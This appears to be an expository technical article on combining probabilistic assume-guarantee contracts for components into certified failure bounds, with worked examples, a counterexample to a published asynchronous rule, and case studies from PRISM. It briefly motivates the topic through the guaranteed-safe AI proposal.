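# Combining probabilistic contracts on components into a bound on the whole system

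## Why a large stochastic model is split into parts

A stochastic model describes a system by its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. The system can be a single pump that is either running or idle, or a power station with all its valves and operators. AI safety researchers use the term "world model" for a model that covers a machine and everything outside it that the machine could affect. Analysts use stochastic models to calculate probabilities, such as how likely a tank is to overflow within a year. A computer can calculate these exactly for a small model but often cannot for a large one, so the analyst has to split the large model into components, establish something about each and combine the results.

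The final result is usually a certified bound, which is an upper or lower limit on a probability, with a proof that the limit holds in the model. Simulation gives only an estimate, which may be above or below the true value. The proof applies only to the model, so if the real pump corrodes in a way that the model leaves out, the bound may be badly wrong for the pump.

A bound can also be true but useless, such as the bound that a tank overflows with probability at most 1. A useful bound is tight, meaning close to the true value, and for rare events the right measure of closeness is the ratio of the bound to the true value. An overshoot of 0.0001 makes the bound only 1% too high when the true probability is 0.01, but about a hundred times too high when it is 10⁻⁶. In the second case, the corresponding success probabilities look almost the same (0.999899 and 0.999999), so it is safer to compare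 failure probabilities.

### How the states multiply

If each component is either working or failed, two components have four joint states, three have eight, and thirty have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Storing one eight-byte number for each joint state takes about 8.6 gigabytes for thirty components, 8.8 terabytes for forty and 9 petabytes for fifty. Storing the transitions between states takes additional memory.

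The number of joint states in a model grows faster with the number of components than with the size of each. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, starts from ten processes with ten states each, which have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states per process raises the total to a little over ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 10²⁰, nearly ten million times as many. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion, and *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes it as the essential challenge in model checking, the automatic and exhaustive search of a model for violations of a stated property.

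Raw state counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because many joint states are unreachable and a program can describe a whole set of states by a formula instead of listing its members. Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, credited such symbolic methods with handling systems of 10¹⁰⁰ states or more, using computation that in practice may grow only polynomially with the number of components. They still found many realistic problems beyond these methods. The difficulty comes from size and interaction together. A thousand two-state components have about 10³⁰¹ joint states, but the system is easy to analyse if no component affects any other.

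Many probabilistic models leave some choices open, such as which of two components moves first or what an operator decides to do. A scheduler is a rule that settles every such choice, and a certified bound has to hold for all schedulers, including the worst case. The probabilities themselves may also be uncertain, so the modeller can give only a set of possible values for each transition. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, point out that joining the components can also make these sets grow exponentially.

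### Joint and marginal probabilities

Suppose three barriers stand between a hazard and the people nearby. The marginal probability that the first barrier fails is the probability that it fails whether or not the other two do. The joint distribution gives the probability of each of the eight possible combinations, such as no barrier failing or only the first and third failing. These eight probabilities add up to 1, so seven numbers determine them all, while there are only three marginal probabilities. With thirty components, there are thirty marginal probabilities, but the joint distribution requires more than a billion numbers.

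Events are independent when the probability of any combination of them is the product of their separate probabilities. If the barriers fail independently, learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the others fail, and the three separate failure probabilities determine the probabilities of all eight cases. Without independence, those three probabilities are not enough. For example, two barriers that each fail with probability 0.1 will both fail with probability 0.01 if they are independent, 0.1 if they always fail together, and 0 if each fails only while the other holds. Testing the barriers one at a time would give the same results in all three situations.

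Splitting a model saves work partly by discarding information about dependence between components. *Compositional probabilistic verification* (lecture slides, SFM-11:CONNECT Summer School, 2011) gives the usual way to join two models. The components move together on every action they share, each moves alone on its private actions, and the probability of a joint step is the product of the two separate probabilities. The random draws within a single step are therefore independent. Dependence builds up over time because a shared action ties what one component can do next to what the other has already done, and because a scheduler may observe both. The shared actions and variables, through which one component affects another, form the interface.

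### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Almost no component behaves well in every environment. Abadi and Lamport (1994) write in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system does what its designers intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, and give the example of a circuit that receives an improper input voltage. A useful claim about a component therefore has two parts: an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about what happens if the assumption holds.

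In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones considered programs that run in parallel and can overwrite each other's data. He attached two conditions to each program. The rely-condition states the interference that its developer may assume, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Earlier methods proved the components of a finished program correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. Jones objected that a failure in this check could expose a mistaken assumption on which people had already built. If both conditions are written down from the start, each developer can work from the specification alone. He acknowledged that he had shown the method to work only for a narrow class of problems and that it did not yet handle deadlock, where programs wait for one another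 forever.

The form that model checkers took up comes from Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*. Its basic statement, as Grumberg and Long restate it, joins an assumption A, a component M and a guarantee G, and it is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. An assume-guarantee rule derives a property of the whole system from such statements, checked on the components one at a time. The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

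1. M₁ always satisfies A.
2. Whenever M₂ is part of a system that satisfies A, that system satisfies G.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂, running together, satisfy G.

The rule is sound because every run of the pair, restricted to M₁, is a run that M₁ can make, so A holds in every run of the pair. The pair therefore contains M₂ and satisfies A, so it satisfies G by the second premise. Neither check requires building the joint state space, since the first involves only M₁ and the second involves M₂ together with A. The saving depends on A being much smaller than M₁. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* remarks that people traditionally wrote assumptions by hand, which limited the method's use in practice. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) names the search for small assumptions that satisfy both premises as the main obstacle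 to automating the method.

If a component's assumption always holds, its guarantee covers every run, but if the assumption holds only with probability at least p, some runs may be left uncovered. In an example from the SFM-11:CONNECT Summer School, a controller shuts down a device and sends a warning first with probability 0.8. The device never fails if it receives a warning, and fails with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The assumption "a warning precedes shutdown" holds with probability at least 0.8, so at most 0.2 of the runs lack a warning, and a tenth of those end in failure. The device therefore avoids failure with probability at least 0.98, which matches the failure probability of exactly 0.02 in the joint model. If the analyst knows only that the device never fails after a warning, every run without a warning has to be counted as a failure, and the bound on the failure probability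 rises to 0.2, ten times the true value.

A component contract is a statement that a component meets a guarantee with at least a given probability whenever its surroundings meet an assumption. Contracts can form a chain, as in Mertens and colleagues' example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that bound holds too, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole system therefore has a lower bound of 0.7, but the true probability could be 0.71 or 0.99.

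Checking a model by components can be much faster than checking it whole, but it is not always faster. The same summer-school slides report timings for a protocol in which three processes use random choices to reach agreement. For a version with 1.4 million states, checking the whole model took 18,971 seconds (more than five hours), and checking it by components took about 30 seconds. For a version with two billion states, the whole-model check ran out of memory, while the component-wise check took under eight minutes. The component-wise method was slower in all four reported cases for time-bounded questions about Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices configure their own network addresses. In the largest case, it took 430.6 seconds, compared with 128.3 for the whole model. The method replaces the joint state space with an optimisation problem, which in the smallest case was almost as big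 as the state space.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Engineers have wanted bounds of this kind for network protocols and industrial plants for decades, and AI safety researchers now want them too. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which the British research programme Safeguarded AI set out to develop. In these approaches, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Where nobody can prove that a violation is impossible, a proved upper limit on its probability could serve instead.

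A world model for a system with any real influence would have to describe the physics of its surroundings and perhaps the behaviour of people. This is too much to write down as a single table of states, so modellers would assemble it from models of separate things, such as a power grid, a factory and the factory's staff. The verifier would then have to analyse the product of all these models. This problem of size would remain even if the world model were flawless, because someone would still have to derive a bound on the whole system from the bounds on its components. Sceptics of the proposal mostly raise a separate and serious doubt about whether a world model can be accurate enough for its guarantees to mean much.

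### Two systems and one target

Two examples show how much that step can differ between systems. The first is a series system of 1,000 components, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and it fails if any component fails. The second is a redundant system of three parallel barriers, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³, and it fails only if all three fail. The target for each system is a certified failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶.

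In the series system, adding the thousand marginal failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁶. This sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one component fails, because it counts every failure at least once. The bound equals the target, so the system meets the target however the components depend on one another. If they are independent, the true probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.9999995 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound is too high by one part in two million. If they always fail together, the true probability is 10⁻⁹, and the bound is a thousand times too high.

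The redundant system is far more sensitive to dependence between failures. If its three barriers fail independently, the system's failure probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of the target. If the barriers fail only when a single event, such as a flood, disables all three, the failure probability is 10⁻³, a thousand times the target. Each barrier's marginal failure probability is the same in both cases. The Fréchet bounds, which are the best possible given only the marginal probabilities, put the upper limit at 10⁻³, so the analyst needs information about how the barriers fail together to establish a lower one.

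Both calculations take the component probabilities as exact and unconditional. In a real certification, these probabilities hold only under certain assumptions and often contain approximation errors. Each step from the component probabilities to the system bound can then widen the bound, sometimes by one part in two million and sometimes by a factor of a thousand. To certify a large model against a target of 10⁻⁶, an analyst has to know which steps widen the bound only slightly, which widen it by orders of magnitude, and what extra knowledge about the components would tighten it again.

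## How assume-guarantee rules carry probabilities between components

Deriving a system bound from component probabilities starts with a proof rule. The rule must hold under every scheduler, including those that make one component's next move depend on what another has already done. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues presented what they describe as the first fully automated assume-guarantee method for models that combine random and nondeterministic choices. Most of its rules are sound, and in simple cases they lose no precision. The rule for components that share no actions is only partly sound, and its error grows as the probabilities get smaller.

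### Probabilistic automata and their schedulers

The method models each component as a probabilistic automaton, which has a set of states, a starting state and an alphabet of named actions. A transition leads from a state, under one action, to a probability distribution over next states. A state may have several transitions, and the automaton does not specify which one is taken.

In the controller-and-device example from the previous section, the controller detects a fault and moves at random to one of two states. With probability 0.8 it reaches the state from which it sends "warn" and then "shutdown", and with probability 0.2 it reaches the state from which it sends "shutdown" at once. The device starts in a state that accepts either signal. Its shutdown can fail only if it was not warned, and then it fails with probability 0.1.

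A scheduler takes the history so far and returns a probability for each available transition, so its choices can be random. It can also leave some probability unassigned, and the automaton stops with that probability. Under a fixed scheduler the automaton is a purely random process, so every event has a single probability. For the device alone, the scheduler determines whether a warning comes, so the failure probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Joining the device to the controller removes this freedom, because the controller's random choice determines which signal comes first.

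The method's assumptions and guarantees are safety properties, meaning that some bad finite sequence of actions never occurs. A small automaton without probabilities can follow the actions and enter an error state as soon as a bad sequence is complete. It needs two states for "fail never occurs" and three for "warn comes before shutdown". Deadlines also fit this form if each clock tick counts as an action, since missing a deadline is then a finite sequence with too many ticks. When the automaton runs alongside the component, the probability of violating the property is the probability of reaching an error state, which ordinary probabilistic model checkers can calculate.

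### The triple and its linear program

A component contract is a triple, written ⟨A⟩≥pA M ⟨G⟩≥pG. It is true if G holds with probability at least pG under every scheduler of M for which A holds with probability at least pA. If A mentions actions that M lacks, a self-loop for each of them is first added to every state of M, so these actions can occur at any time without changing M's state.

Both probabilities in the triple are totals over all the runs that one scheduler produces. With the assumption "warn comes before shutdown with probability at least 0.8", the device's contract covers all the runs of a scheduler that warns in 80% of them, including the 20% without a warning. It gives no bound for a scheduler that warns in 79% of runs, even though the device would behave almost as well.

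Checking a triple means searching for a scheduler that breaks it by satisfying A with probability at least pA but violating G with probability greater than 1 − pG. This is called multi-objective model checking because the search has two objectives, which can conflict. The search uses the product of M with the two error automata and does not involve the other components.

The search becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem in which both the constraints and the quantity to maximise are linear. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the scheduler takes each transition before the outcome is settled. The constraints work like the conservation of flow in a network of pipes:

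- The starting state receives one unit of flow.
- No state sends out more flow than it receives, and any shortfall is the probability of stopping there.
- Each transition divides its flow among the next states according to its fixed probabilities.
- The flow that enters A's error states is at most 1 − pA.

The program then maximises the flow into G's error states. If the maximum is at most 1 − pG, the triple is true. If it is larger, the solution defines a scheduler that violates the triple. In each state, this scheduler chooses each transition with probability equal to that transition's share of the state's flow. The program's size grows polynomially with the size of the product of the one component and the two error automata.

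The device needs only three unknowns: the probability w that "warn" comes first, the probability u that "shutdown" comes first, and the probability f of failure. The constraints are w + u ≤ 1, u ≤ 0.2 and, because a warned device cannot fail, f ≤ 0.1u. The largest possible f is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the guarantee "fail never occurs" holds with probability at least 0.98. This bound is exact because the worst scheduler for the device sends the two signals in the same proportions as the controller does.

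The same calculation works for any pA and gives the largest provable guarantee as pG = 0.9 + 0.1pA. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, an expanded journal version by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues from 2013, treats this line as a trade-off curve that a designer can use to find either value from the other. A guarantee of 0.97 needs pA = 0.7, so the controller may omit the warning with probability at most 0.3. (The article prints this last inequality the wrong way round.) The bound on the probability of failure is a tenth of the probability of a missing warning, so a target of 10⁻⁶ would require a controller that omits the warning with probability at most 10⁻⁵.

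The linear program also helps show how loose a bound might be. Its solution contains a worst-case scheduler for M₂, the component under analysis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues fix M₂'s choices to match that scheduler, which usually leaves a much smaller automaton, then join the result to M₁ and compute a failure probability. The full system can behave this way, so its true worst-case failure probability lies between the computed value and the certified bound.

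### Why the asymmetric rule is sound

The asymmetric rule adds probabilities to the two-premise rule from the previous section. If M₁ satisfies A with probability at least pA under every scheduler, and the triple ⟨A⟩≥pA M₂ ⟨G⟩≥pG is true, then the joint system satisfies G with probability at least pG under every scheduler. The actions in A must belong to M₁, and those in G must belong to M₂ or to A.

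The two premises cover schedulers that act on one component, while a scheduler for the joint system can use the history of both. The proof therefore projects the joint scheduler onto each component. Many joint histories contain the same history of M₁, so the projected scheduler gives each action the conditional probability that M₁ takes it next, given M₁'s history. Any event that involves only M₁'s actions then has the same probability in the joint system as in M₁ under the projected scheduler. Mertens and colleagues define the projection this way and show that their definition agrees with the more complicated formula in the 2013 article.

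With this fact, the proof takes three steps:

1. Take any scheduler for the joint system and project it onto M₁. By the first premise, A holds there with probability at least pA, so it does in the joint system too.
2. Project the same joint scheduler onto M₂, extended with loops for any actions of A that it lacks. A has the same probability there, so by the second premise G holds with probability at least pG.
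3. G has the same probability in the joint system, which proves the conclusion.

Projection is why schedulers must be able to make random choices. From the device's side, the controller's random choice looks like a scheduler that sends "warn" first with probability 0.8. Projection is also why schedulers must be able to stop, since a component may wait forever for a shared action that its partner never offers. Stopping cannot violate a safety property, so the first premise needs checking only against schedulers that keep going. But stopping does produce finite sequences of actions, and the 2013 article defines safety properties over infinite sequences alone. Mertens and colleagues say this leads to technical problems, and their own definition includes finite sequences.

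The proof does not require the components to be independent. Each step compares the probability of one event in the joint system with its probability in one component, so the proof holds even though projection discards the correlation between the two components.

### Chains, circular arguments and sums

Applying the asymmetric rule repeatedly justifies chains of contracts like the one from sender to receiver in the previous section. An analyst can compute the best probability at each link and use it as the assumption for the next. A component may also depend on several assumptions at once, each with its own probability. Every extra assumption adds one constraint to the linear program.

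A chain can certify a very small probability if each component comes into play only when the one before it fails. Suppose the three barriers from the running example stand in a row, each exposed to the hazard only after the previous one fails, and each then fails with probability 10⁻³, whatever the history. The first contract limits the probability of a failure to 10⁻³. The second barrier's linear program reduces this to 10⁻⁶, and the third's reduces it to 10⁻⁹. This result is exact and is a thousandth of the target.

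The resulting probability is small because we assume that a barrier fails with probability 10⁻³ even after the previous one has failed. No step in this chain multiplies marginal probabilities. If a flood had destroyed the first barrier and was now pressing on the second, that assumption would be false, and the second contract would have to state a much higher failure probability.

Sometimes M₁ satisfies A₁, the assumption that M₂ needs, only if M₂ satisfies another assumption, A₂. The circular rule handles this case with three premises: M₂ satisfies A₂ without any assumption, M₁ satisfies A₁ if A₂ holds with its stated probability, and M₂ satisfies G if A₁ holds with its stated probability. The proof applies the asymmetric rule twice. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the circular rule for Zeroconf, the protocol for choosing network addresses, where a new host and the existing network each depend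 on the other's behaviour.

Suppose the controller can send a warning only after the device has reported its condition, which the device does with probability at least 0.99. The controller then warns with probability at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The device therefore receives no warning with probability at most 0.208, so it fails with probability at most 0.0208.

Despite its name, the rule needs a starting point that depends on nothing else, which the unconditional premise about M₂ provides. If the only premises were "M₁ is good with probability 0.9 if M₂ is" and "M₂ is good with probability 0.9 if M₁ is", both would be true even of two components that always go bad together.

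The 2013 article extends these rules from safety properties to a wider class that includes expected times and costs. The extension requires fair schedulers, which let every component act infinitely often with probability 1, because the projection of a fair scheduler never stops. In one example, a machine must finish two jobs. A fast attempt takes one second and fails with probability 0.1, in which case the machine tries again. A slow attempt takes three seconds and always succeeds. Two jobs take 20/9 seconds on average if the machine uses only fast attempts, and each slow attempt adds 17/9 seconds. If the controller never switches the machine off and requests at most 0.5 slow attempts on average, the expected total time is at most 19/6 seconds, or about 3.2.

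Another rule bounds expected costs. If each component keeps its expected cost below some limit, the system's expected cost is below the sum of the limits. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove this for contracts with assumptions. The proof does not require independence, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If each failure counts as a cost of 1, this rule gives the series system the same bound of 10⁻⁶ as the simple sum in the previous section, since the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures.

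### Components that share no actions

Analysing a redundant system requires a bound on the probability that several components all fail. Kwiatkowska and colleagues motivate their asynchronous rule with n separate coin tosses, each of which avoids tails with probability 1/2. The probability that at least one coin avoids tails is 1 − 1/2ⁿ if the tosses are independent, but without using independence, the best lower bound is 1/2.

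The rule applies to two components whose alphabets share no actions. Suppose M₁ satisfies G₁ with probability at least p₁ under assumption A₁, and M₂ satisfies G₂ with probability at least p₂ under assumption A₂. Then, under both assumptions, the probability that at least one guarantee holds is at least p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Equivalently, the probability that both guarantees fail is at most (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

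The rule is correct when there are no assumptions, even though a single scheduler controls both components and can react to either one. Let v₁ be the highest probability, over all schedulers for M₁ alone, that M₁ ever fails from its present state, and define v₂ in the same way for M₂. When M₁ moves, the expected next value of v₁ is at most its present value, because v₁ is already the maximum over all schedulers, and v₂ does not change because M₂ stays where it is. The same holds with the roles exchanged when M₂ moves, and the components never move together because they share no actions. The expected value of the product v₁v₂ therefore never increases. Since the product equals 1 once both components have failed, the probability that both have failed after any number of steps is at most the starting value of v₁v₂, which is the product of the two worst-case failure probabilities.

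The failures can still be dependent under this argument. Suppose each component has a safe mode in which it never fails and a risky mode in which it fails with probability 0.1. A scheduler tosses a fair coin and puts both components into the same mode. Each component then fails with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, twice the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 expected if the failures were independent. This is still below 0.01, the product of the two worst-case probabilities.

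The proof in the 2010 paper instead equates the joint failure probability with the product of the failure probabilities under the two projected schedulers, and the coin toss above shows that this equation can be false. Without assumptions, the conclusion still holds because the worst cases are taken over every scheduler. An assumption excludes some schedulers, which lowers the failure bound for each component. The faulty equation then leads to a false result.

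A minimal counterexample, which neither version of the paper contains, uses two components with no randomness of their own. Each chooses "good" or "bad" at the start and repeats that action forever, and the two components use different names for their actions. For each component, let the assumption and the guarantee both be "bad never occurs", with probability at least 0.9. Both triples are then trivially true. Now let the scheduler make both components bad with probability 0.1 and both good otherwise. Each assumption holds with probability 0.9, as required. At least one component is good with probability 0.9, but the rule gives a lower bound of 0.99, which understates the probability that both are bad by a factor of ten.

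The 2013 article tightens the rule's condition so that neither M₁ nor A₁ may share an action with M₂ or A₂. The counterexample already meets this condition, since each assumption mentions only its own component's actions. It also refutes the article's version for fair schedulers, because the scheduler can let the two components take turns forever. The proof still contains the same product equation.

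An ordinary third component can cause the same error as a scheduler that tosses coins. Suppose a power supply breaks down with probability 0.1 and forces both components to be bad when it does. The power supply satisfies each assumption with probability 0.9, so applying the asynchronous rule and then the asymmetric rule appears to prove a probability of 0.99, when the true value is 0.9. With three barriers that each fail with probability at most 10⁻³ under such an assumption, two uses of the asynchronous rule would give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ where the true value could be 10⁻³, so the system could seem to meet its target while missing it badly.

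The gap is smaller if the components also contain randomness of their own. Take two copies of the device, each with separate signals, and one controller that omits both warnings together with probability 0.2. The unwarned devices fail independently with probability 0.1 each, so both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. An analyst could try to bound this probability in several ways:

| Method | Bound on both devices failing | Valid? |
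|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous rule with the two assumptions | 0.0004 | No |
| Linear program for the pair of devices, with the two assumptions | about 0.0036 | Yes |
| Asynchronous rule without assumptions | 0.01 | Yes |
| Smaller of the two separate failure bounds | 0.02 | Yes |

The invalid bound multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and is five times too low. The last row relies only on the fact that two devices cannot both fail more often than either one does. Dropping the assumptions means treating each device as if it never received a warning, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

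The linear program for the pair gives the best valid bound, but it requires joining the two devices. Its worst-case scheduler follows a more elaborate strategy than the actual controller. With probability 4/11, it picks one device at random and shuts it down without a warning, then withholds the other device's warning only if the first one fails. Each device then goes unwarned with probability 2/11 + 2/110 = 0.2, the most the assumptions allow, and both fail with probability 4/11 × 0.01, about 0.0036.

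The experiments in the 2010 paper seem to use the rule in its safe form. They apply it to the shared coins in successive rounds of a randomised agreement protocol, and the paper describes the resulting property as one that the joined coins satisfy, without mentioning an assumption. The rules that Mertens and colleagues establish for automata with uncertain probabilities include an interleaving rule. The good-or-bad example is a quick test for any rule of this type. If a rule multiplies failure probabilities under separate assumptions, it needs a further condition to exclude the scheduler in that example.

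### Contracts that stand apart from the component

A triple is a statement about one particular automaton, so it cannot be written until someone has modelled the component. Contract theories treat the contract as a separate object, so designers can combine contracts, or replace one with a stricter one, before any component exists. In 2008 Benoît Delahaye and Benoît Caillaud developed a probabilistic theory of this kind, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as a framework of probabilistic contracts for non-probabilistic models.

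A contract is usually a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of runs. A component honours the contract on a run if the run lies outside A or inside G. Composing two contracts gives a new guarantee that the components honour both. It also gives a weaker assumption than the two originals together, because each component's guarantee may supply part of what the other needs, and the surroundings have to provide only the rest.

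The probability attached to a contract is the share of runs on which the component honours it. If one component honours its contract with probability at least α and another with probability at least β, both do so with probability at least α + β − 1, since at worst they break their contracts on different runs. The bounds on their failure probabilities therefore add, as in the series system. A run that violates the assumption counts as honouring the contract, so the analyst must bound the probability of such runs separately. The triple instead counts every run, whether or not it satisfies the assumption.

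In 2017 Jiwei Li, Pierluigi Nuzzo and colleagues proposed stochastic contracts for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process subject to random disturbances. The contracts' assumptions and guarantees are formulas about signals that change over time, and the formulas themselves include the probabilities. For example, a guarantee might require a temperature to stay below its limit with probability at least 0.95. Composition joins the formulas by the same logical scheme as before. If one contract limits a temperature and another limits a pressure, each with probability 0.95, the composed guarantee contains both statements. It does not give the probability that both limits hold together, which could be as low as 0.90.

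## What a contract leaves out, and how loose the bound becomes

A sound proof rule can still give a loose bound, because a contract replaces a whole component with a short description of it. In case studies that Kwiatkowska and colleagues published in 2010, the composed bound for one protocol matched the true error probability wherever they could compute both, but the bound for another was about 9,500 times too high.

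### Two protocols with opposite results

Kwiatkowska and colleagues added their method to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and ran it on a computer with 2 GB of memory, limiting each run to 24 hours. For each model, they compared the composed bound with the value PRISM calculated from the whole model.

The first protocol is randomised consensus, the agreement protocol from the earlier sections. Its processes proceed in rounds, and each round has a shared coin, which is a small protocol built on a random walk. A parameter K sets how far the walk can go. An error occurs if the processes have not decided by round R. The analyst first calculates, for each coin, the worst-case probability that it fails to give every process the same value. The asynchronous rule multiplies these probabilities for the first R − 2 rounds, and the product becomes the assumption for checking the processes.

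PRISM could check eight of the twelve models directly, and in all eight the composed bound equals the true value to the six decimal places printed. With two processes and K = 2, the error probabilities for rounds 3, 4 and 5 are 0.108333, 0.011736 and 0.001271, which are the first, second and third powers of 0.108333. This pattern suggests why the bound is so tight. The only fact the processes seem to need about each coin is whether it gave everyone the same value, and a scheduler can push each coin to its worst probability whatever the earlier coins did. The real coins can therefore produce the worst case that the contract allows.

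For the largest model (2,028,200,209 states), which PRISM could not check as a whole, the composed method gave an error bound of 0.000623 in 471.9 seconds. The linear program has 141,168 variables, the same number as for a version with 150 million states. The two versions differ only in K, which affects only the coins. In the 2013 article, Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeated the experiment in 243.4 seconds on a faster computer.

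The second protocol is Zeroconf, in which a new host picks a network address and sends several probes to check whether another host already uses it. An error occurs when the new host ends up with an address that is already taken.

| Probes | True error probability | Composed bound | Bound divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15 |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 425 |
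| 6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 9,600 |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 9,500 |

The protocol meets a target of 10⁻⁶ with four probes, but the composed bound misses it even with eight. The bound would also mislead a designer deciding how many probes to send, because going from two probes to four makes the true error 27 times less likely but leaves the bound the same to two digits. The composed check was faster, however, taking 107.6 seconds with eight probes, compared with 592.2 seconds for the whole model.

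The 2010 paper calls its composed values "generally good", which is fair for absolute differences, since 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ differ by less than 0.00001. The ratios are much better for quantities that are not tiny. The 2013 article's bounds on the longest expected time for the same protocol to finish are only 17% to 26% too high.

Both papers also bound the probability that the host is still not configured by a deadline. Three of the four bounds are about four times too high, and the remaining entry is a misprint. The 2010 table gives an impossible error probability of 3.3 in both columns. The 2013 table changes the composed value to 0.33 but leaves the direct value at 3.3, so both were probably meant to be 0.33.

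### What one number leaves out

An assumption describes a component by a set of allowed action sequences and a single number, the minimum probability that the component stays within the set. The linear program for the other component searches through every scheduler that meets this minimum, including those that allow behavior the real component could never produce.

Suppose a sender transmits a message up to three times, stopping as soon as it gets through. The channel loses each transmission independently with probability 0.01, so the message fails to arrive with probability 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶, which just meets the target. Now suppose the contract describes the channel only by the assumption "the first transmission gets through", which holds with probability at least 0.99. The worst scheduler for the sender can then lose the first transmission with probability 0.01 and, whenever it does, lose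 the other two as well. The bound on failure is therefore 0.01, ten thousand times the true value.

The three barriers in a row from the previous section did not have this problem, because each barrier's failure probability of 10⁻³ was part of the automaton under analysis, and so the linear program for that barrier contained it. In the new example, all three losses happen inside the channel, and the contract has replaced the channel with one number about the first loss.

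The bound for Zeroconf may be loose for a similar reason. The protocol's true error falls by a factor of about 5.3 with each extra probe, as expected if every probe has the same chance of going unanswered. A single number about the network need not capture that pattern. The 2010 paper does not explain the gap, so this is only a plausible reading of the table.

In the channel example, an analyst can get the exact answer by instead assuming that the first three transmissions are not all lost, which holds with probability at least 0.999999. But to choose this assumption, the analyst has to know in advance which sequence of events leads to failure.

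### Independence that no assumption can express

In some systems, no assumption is good enough. Suppose two barriers meet the same hazard at the same moment. A shared action, "hazard", makes each barrier fail with probability 10⁻³, and each then reports "fail" or "hold" through its own action. The random draws in a shared step are independent, so the probability that both barriers fail is 10⁻⁶.

The second barrier can be analysed alone, assuming that the first reports "fail" with probability at most 10⁻³. The scheduler controls when the first barrier reports, so it can delay that report until the second barrier's outcome is settled and make it "fail" only if the second barrier has failed. The first barrier then fails with probability 10⁻³, which satisfies the assumption, but whenever one barrier fails, so does the other. The resulting bound is 10⁻³, a thousand times too high.

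A more detailed assumption about the first barrier would not improve the bound, because this scheduler already reproduces each sequence of the first barrier's actions with exactly the right probability. Swapping the two barriers or using the circular rule gives the same bound. The asynchronous rule, which would multiply the two probabilities, does not apply because the barriers share the action "hazard".

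With three such barriers, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁹, but contracts on single barriers still give a bound of only 10⁻³. If the analyst joins two of the barriers into one model, their joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes the assumption for the third. The bound then drops to 10⁻⁶, just enough to meet the target. Joining a few well-chosen components can therefore tighten the bound more than adding any number of assumptions.

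A framework is complete if, for every property a system has, some assumption lets the framework's rules prove it. The barrier example shows that the 2013 article's rules are not complete in general, and the article leaves open which models and properties they are complete for. In *Learning Weighted Assumptions for Compositional Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, He, Gao and colleagues (2016) explain that finite automata without probabilities cannot express probabilistic behaviour in general, so rules that use such automata as assumptions are sound but incomplete.

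### More assumptions, and assumptions found by machine

The simplest way to describe a component more fully is to use several assumptions at once. For the channel, adding the assumption that the first two transmissions are both lost with probability at most 10⁻⁴ lowers the sender's failure bound from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. Adding that the first three are all lost with probability at most 10⁻⁶ lowers the bound to 10⁻⁶.

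Each new assumption adds another automaton to the product that the linear program has to cover. In the worst case the sizes multiply, so ten assumptions with three states each could make the product about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as large.

The analyst can also use richer assumptions, such as that something eventually happens. Kwiatkowska and colleagues did this when they checked whether Zeroconf terminates and how long it takes. The linear program had 151,503 variables, while the complete models had 13,474 to 163,229 states. The composed check was slower in all twelve cases, taking about 15 to 17 seconds compared with 0.9 to 10.7 seconds for the whole model. The composed check proved that Zeroconf terminates with probability 1, which is the exact answer.

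People constructed all these assumptions by hand. In 2010 and 2011 Lu Feng, Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker automated the task with L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown set of sequences by querying a "teacher". L* queries whether particular sequences belong to the set, then proposes an automaton for it. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence it misclassifies, and L* revises it. In verification, a model checker serves as the teacher and tests whether the proposed assumption is enough to prove the property.

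Learning saves the analyst's time and may produce a better assumption than a person would, but the result is still a set of sequences and a number. For the two barriers above, the best learned assumption would give the same bound of 10⁻³ as the best handmade one.

### Assumptions that are themselves models

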